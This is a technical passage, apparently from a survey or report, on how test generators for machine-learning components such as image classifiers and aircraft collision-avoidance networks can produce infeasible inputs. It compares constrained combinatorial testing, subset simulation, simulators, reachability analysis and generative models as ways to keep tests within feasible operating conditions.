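The share of corners that are feasible depends on how the constraints overlap. Suppose instead that all five constraints involve the same parameter, and that when it is at its maximum, none of five other parameters can be at theirs. All 512 corners with that parameter at its minimum are feasible. Of the 512 with it at its maximum, only the 16 that have the five others at their minimums are feasible. That leaves 528 feasible corners, more than twice as many as before, with the same number of constraints. A tester can't estimate how many tests are wasted by counting constraints, but a program can check all 1,024 corners in an instant.

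Testers who want a shorter list often use combinatorial interaction testing. As Arif, Hartung and colleagues explain in *TestifAI* (2026), this method builds a small set of tests in which every combination of values for any two parameters (or any three, and so on) appears at least once. Six tests are enough to cover every pair of values for ten two-valued parameters. But a set built without constraints has to cover every pair, including the five impossible ones. Each test covers 45 pairs, so deleting an infeasible test later may also remove the only test of several feasible pairs.

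### Independent changes to pixels and sensors

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change to an input limited only by its mathematical size. The tester starts from a real input x with correct answer y and looks for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(h(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here h is the model, L measures its error and ε is the size limit. Testers most often use the maximum norm, under which ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single value. Each pixel or sensor reading can then move up or down by up to ε, independently of the others.

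Real causes usually change several readings together. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of three meters in a power grid. By Kirchhoff's law, the current at meter 1 must equal the sum of the currents at meters 2 and 3. Suppose the meters read 10, 6 and 4 amperes, and a norm-bounded test may change each reading by up to ε = 0.5 amperes. If the current through meter 2 rises by 0.5 amperes, the readings become 10.5, 6.5 and 4, which the law allows. The test may also try 10.5, 5.5 and 3.5, which violates the law because the currents at meters 2 and 3 add up to only 9 amperes.

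The permitted changes fill a cube, and the feasible ones lie on a flat slice through it, where δ₁ = δ₂ + δ₃. Even if the meters are imprecise enough to allow a mismatch of 0.1 amperes, only about 15% of the cube is feasible. All eight corners are infeasible, with mismatches of 0.5 or 1.5 amperes. The fast gradient sign method, a popular shortcut, moves every reading by the full ε in whichever direction increases the error, so it always returns one of these corners unless the error is insensitive to one of the readings.

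A faulty meter could still produce readings that break the physical rules, but Li and colleagues assume that a gateway removes them before they reach the model.

Pixels obey no equation as simple as Kirchhoff's law, but their values are related because they share causes. A passing cloud darkens a whole field, and an out-of-focus lens mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Whether independent changes are realistic depends on their size. If ε is one brightness level out of 255, ordinary sensor noise can change a pixel by that much, so each altered image is possible. Each is also extremely unlikely, since even a 32 × 32 colour image can be altered in about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ such ways, and the search picks one of the worst. If ε is 0.3 of the full scale, each value can change by up to 76 levels, and no working camera produces noise like that in daylight.

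The same limit also excludes many images that cameras do record, because fog or dusk can change many pixels by more than 76 levels. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023) argues that small distortions and natural image changes have different mathematical properties and need different tests, even though neither changes the label a person would give the image.

Some researchers have built the norm bound into the definition of a corner case. Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021) begin *Corner Case Data Description and Detection* with a collision between a Tesla and a trailer, which they attribute to the trailer's white colour against a bright sky and its high ride height. That is a corner case in the ordinary sense, and clearly feasible. But their formal definition counts any input as a corner case if a change no larger than ε leads the model to misclassify it, so an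 unremarkable image near the border between two classes would qualify.

### Stacked image corruptions

Synthetic corruptions are programs that alter a whole image to imitate conditions such as blur, camera noise or fog. They are more realistic than independent pixel changes, but a tester can still produce infeasible images by raising the severity beyond anything the camera would record, or by combining conditions that do not occur together. For example, a program that adds thick fog to a sunny photograph may leave the sharp shadows in place, although the fog would have scattered the sunlight that cast them.

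TestifAI, which Arif and colleagues presented in April 2026, systematically combines corruptions. Each corruption has six levels, where 0 means none, so three corruptions give 216 combinations and four give 1,296. All four corruptions are present in 625 of the 1,296. The model passes if it still gives the answer that was correct for the original image.

For driving scenes, the highest settings multiply each pixel value by 3 to raise the contrast and add 100 to raise the brightness, on a scale that ends at 255. If the program adjusts contrast first, every value above 51 becomes 255, so most of a daylight scene turns white. If it adjusts brightness first, even a black pixel reaches 300 and is cut off at 255, so the whole image turns white. An overexposed camera can also record a white frame, but nobody could tell which vehicles are in it, so it is no longer fair to expect the original answer.

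Arif and colleagues leave the choice of corruptions and levels to application experts and acknowledge that TestifAI does not assess whether a combination is valid. They offer an optional filter based on an image-quality score. They warn against treating severe combinations as invalid, since weather and sensor effects often coincide. In two of their driving images, the severity levels add up to 10. They consider one probably valid and the other probably invalid, so a cap on total severity would either keep both or discard both.

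### Searching for failures

Many test generators search for errors by altering an input and keeping the alteration if it increases the model's error. Training ties a model's outputs to correct answers only near the training data. Further away, the outputs depend on how the model extrapolates, so errors tend to be more common and the search tends to end up there.

Even a small gap in the constraints can cause infeasible inputs to account for most of the failures. Suppose 5% of the inputs that a generator can reach are infeasible, and the model fails on half of those but on only 1% of the feasible ones. Then about 72% of the failures come from infeasible inputs. A search that concentrates on the most failure-prone region will raise that share further.

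Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, objected that test generators did not account for the distribution of the data, which made it hard to judge whether the errors they found were meaningful. Filtering out unfamiliar inputs removed up to 55% of the failing tests on one set of photographs.

Formal verifiers, which use mathematical methods to prove a property or find an input that violates it, have the same problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a test of whether networks that read handwritten digits are always highly confident when they assign an image to a given digit. With no restriction on the images, the counterexamples were "often random noise and arguably of little value". This is unsurprising, because almost all of the roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels look like noise. The counterexamples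 became much more meaningful when the test was restricted to images that resembled the data, as judged by a second network trained to reconstruct digits. *VeriFlow* (2024) makes a similar comparison with a different model of the data.

An input can be unlike the training data and still be feasible. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that finds big rocks in photographs from NASA's Mars rovers. The researchers changed the weather in the photographs with a diffusion model, a program that generates realistic images from a written description, and found that the rock detector failed when they added a dust storm. Dust storms occur on Mars, although the available data contained none. A tester who discarded every unfamiliar input would miss this failure.

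### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test has run. It says little about a neural network, because almost any input runs all the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit of the network that computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

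coverage(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

A test set covers a neuron if at least one input raises the neuron's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The remaining neurons appear to represent untested behaviour, so a test generator can aim to activate them. But nothing in the network's arithmetic or training guarantees that a feasible input can activate a given neuron. If none of the 10,000 ordinary digits activates it, an odd-looking image may be the easiest way to do so.

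Later coverage targets counted unusual activations directly. *DeepHunter* (2018) used two criteria for activations that "go beyond a normal region", meaning the range produced by the training data, which ordinary inputs rarely do. It raised coverage on one criterion from 0.7% to 10.3% for one network, and from 0.04% to 3.1% for another. These gains are a success by the chosen measure, which counts only departures from the training data.

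*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questioned the whole approach. It argued that natural inputs are very sparse in the space that structural coverage criteria divide up, while inputs crafted to cause errors occur throughout it. On this view, researchers had found faults because they were searching for failures, and had wrongly credited high coverage.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) investigated this question in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, using eight networks and three datasets of handwritten digits, small photographs and driving scenes. They used two algorithms, including the norm-bounded search described above, to alter the images to cause errors. They added a term to each algorithm's objective that evened out the activations within a layer, which tends to raise coverage, and varied the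 term's weight from 0 to 100,000. This produced 2,095 test sets of about 100 images each. For each combination of network, algorithm and threshold, they calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set.

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations (of 64) | Negative correlations (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
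| Evenness of the network's answers | 3 | 21 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two statistical scores, one for how recognisable and varied the images are and one for how closely they resemble the originals. In one pair of test sets, the first had 29% coverage and a distance of 0.10 from the originals, and the second had 33% coverage and a distance of 2.96.

The researchers altered 30 correctly classified examples of each digit to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8, so its predictions were less evenly spread across the digits. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of other digits even before alteration, so an algorithm can raise coverage by making other digits resemble an 8 to the network.

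They also ran the published code of DeepXplore and of DeepTest, another coverage-guided generator. Many of the resulting driving scenes were completely white but were still labeled with their original steering angles.

According to the paper's abstract, higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected. The data support only the weaker conclusion that coverage has no dependable relation to the number of errors found, since the correlations ranged from −0.83 to 0.76 depending on the network, algorithm and threshold. The naturalness results are more consistent in direction, although more than half of those for the norm-bounded search were not statistically significant. The naturalness scores also measure resemblance to existing images, which is not quite the same as feasibility. A realistic picture of a dust storm would score badly against photographs taken in clear weather.

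Harel-Canada and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that full neuron coverage is the right goal. If one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs, a single image with both objects covers both neurons, but a tester who stops there has never tried either object alone. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and full coverage may require only a few of them.

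Researchers have continued to develop more elaborate coverage criteria. A leading one, Neural Coverage (NLC), appeared in 2023 and accounts for how neurons vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) found that NLC breaks two basic principles of a coverage measure, that adding a test should never lower the score and that the order of the tests should not affect it. The paper also questions the experiments behind NLC. Arif and colleagues treat the older finding as settled and cite the unnatural inputs as a weakness of coverage-guided tools.

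### Why testers use these methods anyway

One reason is that altering existing images is easier than collecting new ones. Once a tester has a labelled dataset, a program can alter it as often as needed, whereas a new photograph of a rare condition may require a flight or a long wait. TestifAI's 216 combinations of three corruptions, applied to 10,000 images, require 2.16 million runs of the model but no new photographs or labels. Arif and colleagues cut the number of runs by 60–80% by testing only one or two corruptions at a time and predicting the rest.

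Standard distortions also let people compare models. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe a widely used score that compares a model's error rates at five severity levels of a corruption with those of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Anyone can run the same test on any image classifier without knowing where it will operate.

The comparison can mislead if some of the levels are infeasible. Suppose model A has error rates of 10, 12, 15, 50 and 70% at the five levels, and model B has 15, 18, 22, 40 and 55%. B has the lower total (150 versus 157). But if the two highest levels are worse than anything the camera will record, only the first three matter, and A has the lower total on those (37 versus 55).

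Simple limits on inputs also make formal proofs possible. A verifier can often calculate bounds on a network's output when each input may vary within a fixed interval. Most physical relations between inputs would complicate the calculation, and the tools may be unable to express them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest whose standard specification format has no trigonometric functions. The designers of a power-grid problem therefore had to build the trigonometric equations into the network itself.

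If a proof shows that a property holds for every input in a box, it holds for every feasible input in that box, so including infeasible inputs does no harm. But if the verifier finds a violation at an infeasible input, this doesn't show whether the property holds for the feasible ones. The contest awards 10 points for a correct proof and 10 for a correct counterexample, even if the counterexample could never occur.

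Current methods differ mainly in who or what is responsible for feasibility.

| Method | What it varies | What limits the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Kaulen and colleagues: image classification | From one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | Size of the change |
| Kaulen and colleagues: remaining life of an aircraft part | 2 to 16 sensor inputs, by 5–40% | Size of the change |
| Kaulen and colleagues: power grid | Electrical loads | Size of the change, which "does not exactly match physical laws" |
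| Kaulen and colleagues: images of a vehicle ahead | Its distance and four settings of an image generator | What the generator can produce |
| Arif and colleagues | Up to four stacked corruptions | The user's choices and an optional quality filter |
| Mozumder and colleagues | Objects, colours, backgrounds and weather | The image generator and the user's list of irrelevant features |

Collins Aerospace proposed the aircraft-part problem as a realistic use of neural networks in aviation. The network receives measurements from a set of sensors at successive moments. If a test changes a few measurements by up to 40% and leaves the rest alone, the input can describe a part whose temperature jumps and recovers between two readings. Such a jump is more likely to come from a sensor fault than from a change in the part.

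Mozumder and colleagues describe pixel changes, whole-image corruptions and simple geometric changes as the traditional focus of robustness testing. Their own tool is one of a newer group that aims for photorealism. One of their requirements is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The tool alters features that should not affect whether this requirement applies, such as the other vehicle's colour, and assumes that it still applies afterwards. That assumption is safe for a change from red to blue, but it can fail if the generator replaces a small car with a truck, because the gap may change as well. A photorealistic image could then show a scene to which the requirement no longer applies.

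None of these methods starts from an ODD with constraints, although a user of TestifAI or SeFaR could choose settings to match one.

### The case for testing beyond likely inputs

*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) and *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models* (Greer, 2022) argue against relying on tests that use only inputs drawn from real operation. They object that average accuracy gives every example and every error the same weight. A model that is right 99% of the time may have a severe weakness within the other 1%. For a driving system, misidentifying a pedestrian is a much more serious error than misidentifying a can on the street, but both count as one mistake.

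If a condition arises on one flight in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 flights has a 90% chance of containing no example of it, even though a large fleet would meet it many times a year. Testers therefore have to create or seek out such cases deliberately, and the severity of a failure is a better guide to which cases to create than the frequency of the condition alone.

This is a strong argument for testing rare conditions but a much weaker one for testing impossible ones. A rare failure can still be a large risk if its consequence is severe, because risk is probability multiplied by severity. An impossible condition has zero probability, so its risk is zero however severe the consequence would be. Rostamzadeh and colleagues themselves ask for corner cases "of interest specific to the task" and for severity ratings that reflect where the system will operate, and a completely white driving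 scene with a steering angle attached meets neither request.

Their argument extends to some inputs outside the ODD. They recommend testing the model together with the other components of the system, because those components can pass on impossible readings when they fail, as a blocked pitot tube does. Testers of conventional avionics already check abnormal inputs for this reason.

Using infeasible distortions to stand in for unforeseen conditions is a harder case. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that real changes in the data are often unanticipated, and that artificial distortions can serve as a proxy for them. This is reasonable if models that cope better with the distortions also cope better with real changes, which testers can check only against real changes that have already occurred. Without that check, testers can rank models on artificial images but can't estimate how any of them will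 perform in service. Ben Braiek and Khomh also hold that robustness is hard to assess until somebody specifies which changes the model must withstand and how much performance it may lose. For a component with an ODD, specifying the changes has to start from the ODD's constraints, which these test methods leave out.

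## Generating tests confined to feasible conditions

A test generator can produce candidates freely and discard those that break a constraint, or it can build only candidates that satisfy it. Discarding is simpler, but the number of candidates needed for each usable test rises quickly with the number of constraints. In the ten-parameter example, five separate constraints left about one corner in four. Twenty such constraints would leave only 0.3%, so the generator would need about 315 candidates for each usable test. This matters a lot if a simulator has to render each candidate as an image before it can be checked, but hardly at all if candidates are lists of numbers that a program can check instantly.

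In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan (2025) measured this drawback for a very simple constraint, that every pixel value must lie between 0 (black) and 255 (white). Their tool, MuL2, takes many correctly classified images at once and moves each one a fixed distance in a random direction. Handwritten digits have black backgrounds, so about half of the random changes to background pixels would make them darker than black. When a pixel is already at a limit, MuL2 reverses any change that would push it past that limit. For pixels that start near a limit and overshoot it, the researchers compared discarding the whole image with moving the pixel back to the limit. Each run lasted two hours and started from the same 1,000 digits.

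| Treatment of illegal pixel values | Images rejected | Errors found, LeNet1 | Errors found, LeNet5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None during generation | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse some changes, then discard | 98.5% | 4,897 | 123 |
| Reverse some changes, then move to the limit | 0% | 10,798 | 554 |

Moving out-of-range pixels back to the limit finds more errors, but the resulting images are no longer a uniform sample. They cluster at the limits and lie closer to the originals than the chosen distance, so the share that fail can't be used to estimate the failure rate at that distance.

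Downing and Bultan call an image feasible if each pixel is within its own range. This domain is box-shaped and includes random noise. Infeasible tests can also be discarded or repaired when constraints link several values. For the three power meters that must obey Kirchhoff's law, discarding infeasible tests would reject about 85% of the random changes. A generator that changes only meters 2 and 3, and calculates meter 1 as their sum, doesn't have to reject any.

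### Combinations with forbidden pairs

When the conditions are categories, such as types of weather, testers can list the combinations and exclude the infeasible ones. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) tested AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. They described each scene by 3 times of day, 4 levels of cloud, 6 backgrounds, 4 seasons and 5 types of weather, which gives 1,440 combinations. A language model chose which combinations to try, and an image generator produced the scenes. No rule excluded any combination, so the list includes thunderstorms under a clear sky and snowfall in summer.

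Of the 1,440 combinations, 216 are infeasible because they pair a clear sky with heavy rain, snow or a thunderstorm. Another 54 have summer snowfall under cloud, but 9 of these are feasible because one of the six backgrounds is tall mountains, where it does snow in summer. The rule against summer snowfall must therefore include the background as well as the season and the weather. Removing the 216 and the other 45 leaves 1,179 combinations.

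Testers can also build constraints into a pairwise test set. The table shows such a set for a lowland airport with three two-valued conditions, before and after the tester forbids snow under a clear sky and snow in summer.

| Test | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear, summer, dry | Clear, summer, dry |
| 2 | Clear, winter, snow (forbidden) | Clear, winter, dry |
| 3 | Overcast, summer, snow (forbidden) | Overcast, summer, dry |
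| 4 | Overcast, winter, dry | Overcast, winter, snow |

Deleting tests 2 and 3 from the first set removes every test with snow and leaves four feasible pairs uncovered, including snow with an overcast sky. The second set covers all ten feasible pairs, still in four tests.

To build such a set, a program lists all pairs, removes the forbidden ones and adds tests one at a time, choosing each to cover as many of the remaining pairs as it can without breaking a rule. It must also detect pairs that are excluded only by several rules together, or it will search for tests that do not exist. For example, if snow requires an overcast sky and sun glare requires a clear one, snow and glare cannot coincide, even though no rule mentions both.

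Covering every pair of conditions in the *AutoODD* scenes takes at least 30 tests, because there are 30 pairs of background and weather. But 30 tests can include at most 30 of the 120 combinations of background, weather and season, so they could easily miss a failure that needs three particular conditions. Arif and colleagues note that pairwise testing assumes most failures need only a few conditions. In their experiments, results for one and two image corruptions predicted average robustness to three and four with an error below 7%. They still advise running some three-way tests when a model may react to combinations in ways that pairs do not reveal.

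One image per pair is also weak evidence of how a machine-learning model handles that pair. In ordinary software, two tests that run the same code with similar values usually behave alike, but an image classifier can get one foggy scene right and the next one wrong. Each row of the table therefore needs many images.

### Sampling from a dependency model

Pairwise testing gives every permitted pair equal weight, whereas a dependency model, such as a vine copula or a Bayesian network, produces combinations about as often as they occur in service. Testers can then estimate the probability of a failure as well as find examples of it. But serious failures are rare, so they take many simulations to find. If an accident has a probability of one in 10 million per flight, 100 million simulated flights will contain only about ten accidents.

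Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation* (Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applies it to aircraft that run off the end of the runway. The paper's physical model takes twelve quantities from flight data, including headwind, landing mass, touchdown point and the delay before braking. It calculates the stop margin, the length of runway left when the aircraft stops, which is negative in an overrun.

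Suppose the program first simulates 1,000 landings and selects the 100 with the smallest margins, all below 600 metres. It then varies those 100 slightly, in a way that respects the original probabilities, and keeps only landings with margins below 600 metres. From these it again selects the worst tenth, and it continues until enough landings end in an overrun. The probability of an overrun is the product of the probabilities of the stages:

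P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ₋₁)

Here F is an overrun and F₁, F₂ and so on are the successively lower thresholds. If each stage has a probability of one in ten, seven stages together reach a probability of one in 10 million. With 1,000 landings per stage, of which 100 carry over from the stage before, this takes 6,400 simulated landings. The estimate is less precise than it would be if the landings within each stage were independent, because the new landings resemble the ones they came from.

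The basic method draws each value independently. Höhndorf and colleagues added a vine copula, which gives the values the dependencies found in flight records. Without it, the simulation might combine a late touchdown with gentle braking more often than real pilots do. According to Stefani and colleagues, Höhndorf and other researchers used the same combination of sampling and copula in 2024 to focus the verification of AI systems on realistic parts of the ODD. Stefani and colleagues caution that measuring the dependencies takes more effort as the number of parameters grows. A full vine copula for twelve quantities, for example, has 66 pairwise parts to estimate.

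The choice of dependency model can greatly change the estimated probability of failure. *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) estimated the probability that a dome would sag too far under load. Compared with the vine copula result, the estimate was about 100 times higher when the loads were treated as independent and about 10 times higher with a Gaussian copula. Dependence made the dome safer by spreading the load more evenly, but it raises the risk when one storm brings both extreme wind and extreme rain.

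One weakness that matters especially for ML components is that most copulas make impossible combinations improbable without ruling them out, and subset simulation is designed to find improbable failures. Suppose the real probability of failure is one in 10 million, the dependency model gives impossible combinations a probability of one in a million, and the component fails on half of those. The estimate will then be six times too high, and five out of six failures will be impossible. Testers therefore have to check exact constraints at every stage, even if the dependency model fits the records well.

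Subset simulation also needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. The stop margin is a natural choice. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* uses a composite that includes the brake threat number, which compares the braking a car needs with the braking it has available. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so it provides no such measure. Its stated confidence can serve as a substitute, but networks sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. If a network fails only in a small range of conditions and performs normally all around it, nothing guides the simulation towards the failures.

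Testers who lack flight records can still use the method with assumed distributions. Spencer (2020) did this for driving scenarios, basing each parameter's distribution on data or expert assumptions and linking the parameters with a Bayesian network. The resulting probability is partly an expert's guess, even if the simulation calculates it precisely.

### Varying physical causes in a simulator

Both approaches produce lists of conditions, which must then be turned into the data that the component receives. A simulator does this by calculating effects from causes. The tester sets the time, place, visibility and camera position, and the simulator renders the image. If it models the sun and the fog, the shadows will match the fog, unlike in a photograph with fog added afterwards. The tester also knows the correct answer because they placed every object in the scene.

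A simulator enforces only the relations its programmers built into it. Some will render heavy snowfall at 25 °C on request, so the tester should check the constraints before the run. The simulator also omits effects that nobody programmed, such as insects on the lens. Building the simulator and comparing it with reality take the most work.

For a system that acts over time, the feasible states depend on where a simulation starts. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the flights behind the VerticalCAS coverage counts began about 55 seconds before closest approach. The simulation computed every later state from the starting state, so each is feasible if the starting state and the flight model are. However, testers can't easily steer a simulation into a bin they still need to cover. The collision-avoidance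 system begins to act about 30 seconds before closest approach and, if it works, keeps the aircraft out of the most dangerous bins.

Testers can instead start the simulation inside the missing bin. This is quick, but there may be no sequence of events that leads to the starting state. For example, the previous advisory might be a strengthened order to climb while the aircraft is descending at full speed, which could happen only if the pilot had ignored the earlier orders. Testers have to know whether the system can reach such a state to decide whether it belongs in the campaign.

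### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates all the states a system could enter from a given set of starting states. It covers the closed loop, in which the component's output changes the aircraft's motion and the motion changes the component's next input. Julian and Kochenderfer used it to prove that the VerticalCAS networks prevent near-collisions with an intruder in level flight.

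The possible encounters were divided into 653,600 cells by relative altitude, the ownship's vertical rate and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The cells were smallest where the two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude. A verification program then determined every advisory that each of the nine networks could give anywhere in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.54 hours of processor time.

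The analysis started with all cells at 40 seconds. For each cell and each advisory possible there, the equations of motion gave the cells the aircraft could occupy one second later, and those cells formed the next reachable set. Julian and Kochenderfer also added the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range at every step, because an intruder could enter from above or below. They repeated the calculation until the set contained a near-collision or stopped changing.

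No near-collision cell entered the set. When the time ran out, the closest reachable intruder was 390 ft above or below the ownship. The aircraft might then continue side by side, so the researchers extended the calculation until the set stopped changing 29 seconds later, when the minimum gap was 530 ft. They also varied how far the pilot's acceleration could differ from the expected values. The minimum gap was 101 ft with a tolerance of 5 ft/s², just above the 100 ft threshold, but it fell to 12 ft with a tolerance of 6 ft/s², and the proof failed.

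Unreachable cells needed no special treatment because the calculation never enters them, so a bad advisory there can't affect the result. This is a better reason for ignoring a state than an expert's opinion that it looks unlikely. However, the method overestimates what is reachable, because it treats an aircraft that may touch a cell as if it could be anywhere in it and receive any advisory possible there. If the assumptions hold, every cell outside the computed set is unreachable, but some cells inside it may be unreachable too. The near-collision at 6 ft/s² could therefore result from the overestimate, and testers would have to simulate flights to find out.

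The assumptions also limit what testers can safely exclude. Many cells are unreachable only because the networks steer the aircraft away from them. If developers retrain the networks, those cells may become reachable, and a campaign that permanently excluded them would miss the new danger. To remove states from the ODD, testers should calculate which states the aircraft can reach whatever advisories the networks issue. The altitude limit for VerticalCAS works this way, since it depends only on how fast the aircraft can climb or descend.

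The analysis also assumes that an intruder first appears either 40 seconds away or at the edge of the altitude range, so it excludes an intruder whose transponder starts working 15 seconds before closest approach at almost the same altitude. The pilot model is also narrower than the one used to design the system. The designers allowed a pilot with no active advisory to accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s², but the widest successful proof covers only accelerations up to 8 ft/s². Julian and Kochenderfer explain that a proof has to rule out every possible near-collision, however improbable, so it needs tighter limits than a design that weighs probabilities. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead calculates a probability from a random model of the aircraft's motion.

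The computation required rises steeply with the complexity of the system. HorizontalCAS, a companion system that gives turning advisories, needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. Allowing for a position error of up to 5% made the network calculations take about 100 times as long, and the proof then failed because the networks could keep reversing their advisories. Without this allowance, the analysis does not cover cases like the blocked pitot tube, where an aircraft in a reachable state produces a reading that belongs to an unreachable state.

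### Images from a generative model

Camera images are harder to divide into cells than altitudes. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) found no established method for mathematically describing the images a system might encounter. Researchers instead use a generative model, a network that learns to produce images like those in a collection.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried this on a controller that uses a wing-mounted camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and pointing up to 30 degrees away from the runway's direction. They reduced each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels, the format the controller uses.

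Katz and colleagues then trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from the originals. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position and heading and two latent variables. These variables have no assigned meaning, but they can represent other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The researchers joined a simplified version of the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for reachability analysis.

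An analysis that divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft comes close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point away from the centre.

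These guarantees hold for every image that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs. That set of images is larger than necessary in one respect, because the latent variables can take any values at each step, whereas the view from a real aircraft changes gradually as it moves. The set may also be too small. When Katz and colleagues trained a simplified generator in the usual adversarial way, it produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator would have covered only a runway without dashes. They noticed the problem and instead used a version they had trained to copy the output of a larger generator.

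Katz and colleagues also found that latent values near the ends of their range often produced images with visible defects. They therefore narrowed the range of both latent variables from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the latent space. This is a reasonable way to exclude infeasible images, but it may also exclude unusual feasible ones. To check for this, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator could produce, and found that narrowing the ranges changed it little. That check can only detect the loss of views that were in the training data, and all the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. The researchers left other weather and other times of day for future work.

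Testers who want failures rather than proofs can search the latent space directly, changing the latent values and keeping changes that make the component perform worse. The results tend to look more natural than those from changing pixels, although people still have to judge whether they are valid. Testers can also apply combinatorial testing to the latent variables. Arif and colleagues object that the resulting images need not correspond to any meaningful change. ODD constraints are also hard to use in such a search, because no latent variable is labelled "visibility". A generator avoids this problem for visibility if it takes visibility as a named input, as the generator for the taxiing aircraft does with position.

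### Comparing the tests with expected conditions

A generator can obey every constraint and still produce nearly the same test repeatedly. In their paper on coverage-driven verification, Stefani and colleagues therefore first compare the tests with the conditions expected in service. If the distribution of any parameter is wrong, testers add data and repeat the comparison. They look for missing combinations only after the distributions are right, because adding data also changes which combinations the set contains.

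The expected distribution of each parameter should come from real data if possible, or else from simulations, physical assumptions or expert knowledge, in that order. The main measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the expected share of cases in interval x, and Q(x) is the share in the test data. D is zero if the two distributions match. The paper treats values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. A second measure, Cramér's V, comes from the standard chi-squared test but corrects for the number of cases. Without the correction, the 1.97 million rows of simulated flights made even trivial differences count as significant.

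| VerticalCAS parameter | Intervals with data | D | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Ownship's vertical rate | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |

The altitude data cover 90% of the intervals, but most cases have the intruder within 500 ft, which the coverage figure alone does not show. The poor score may be due more to the expected distribution than to the tests. Stefani and colleagues had no operational records, so they assumed a broad bell curve for altitude, and they acknowledge that real encounters concentrate at small altitude differences. The two measures also give conflicting results for the same data, partly because D heavily penalises empty intervals.

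The main limitation for corner cases is that the comparison checks one parameter at a time. A set of tests could match the expected distributions of altitude and vertical rate without including any case where both are extreme. The later search for missing combinations is meant to find such gaps. But if testers fill them with many corner cases, the tests no longer match the expected distribution, and testers must return to the first step. A practical solution is to keep two sets, one that resembles ordinary operation and one that focuses on corner cases.

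### Rare conditions that the model leaves out

Each of these methods relies on a model of the world, such as a list of rules, a copula, a simulator or a generator. Christensen and colleagues warn that the definition of a complex system's operating conditions is often incomplete. If the model leaves out a condition, the tests will not cover it, however many are generated.

A corner-case campaign is supposed to find rare feasible conditions, but these are the most likely to be missing from the generated tests. A generative model may not learn to reproduce a condition that appears in only one training image, since one image contributes almost nothing to the training objective. Copulas are also least reliable where several variables take extreme values at once.

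Testers can look for such gaps by collecting real rare cases from incident reports, service records and pilots, and keeping them out of the data used to build the model. For each case, they can ask whether the method could have produced it. With combinatorial testing, this means checking that the rules permit the combination, and with reachability analysis, that the state is in the reachable set. For a generative model, testers can apply Katz and colleagues' distance measure to the rare images instead of the training images. If the generated image nearest to a photograph of a snow-covered runway still shows bare asphalt, a proof over the generated images does not cover snow, and testers need real or simulated winter images before making any claim about it.

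## Checking whether generated inputs are valid

A program can check a list of numbers against written constraints, but images have no such constraints to check against. A generator may have changed a photograph in ways that nobody recorded. After testing, people therefore have to inspect the images that caused failures, or build a program to do so, and decide which of them are valid inputs.

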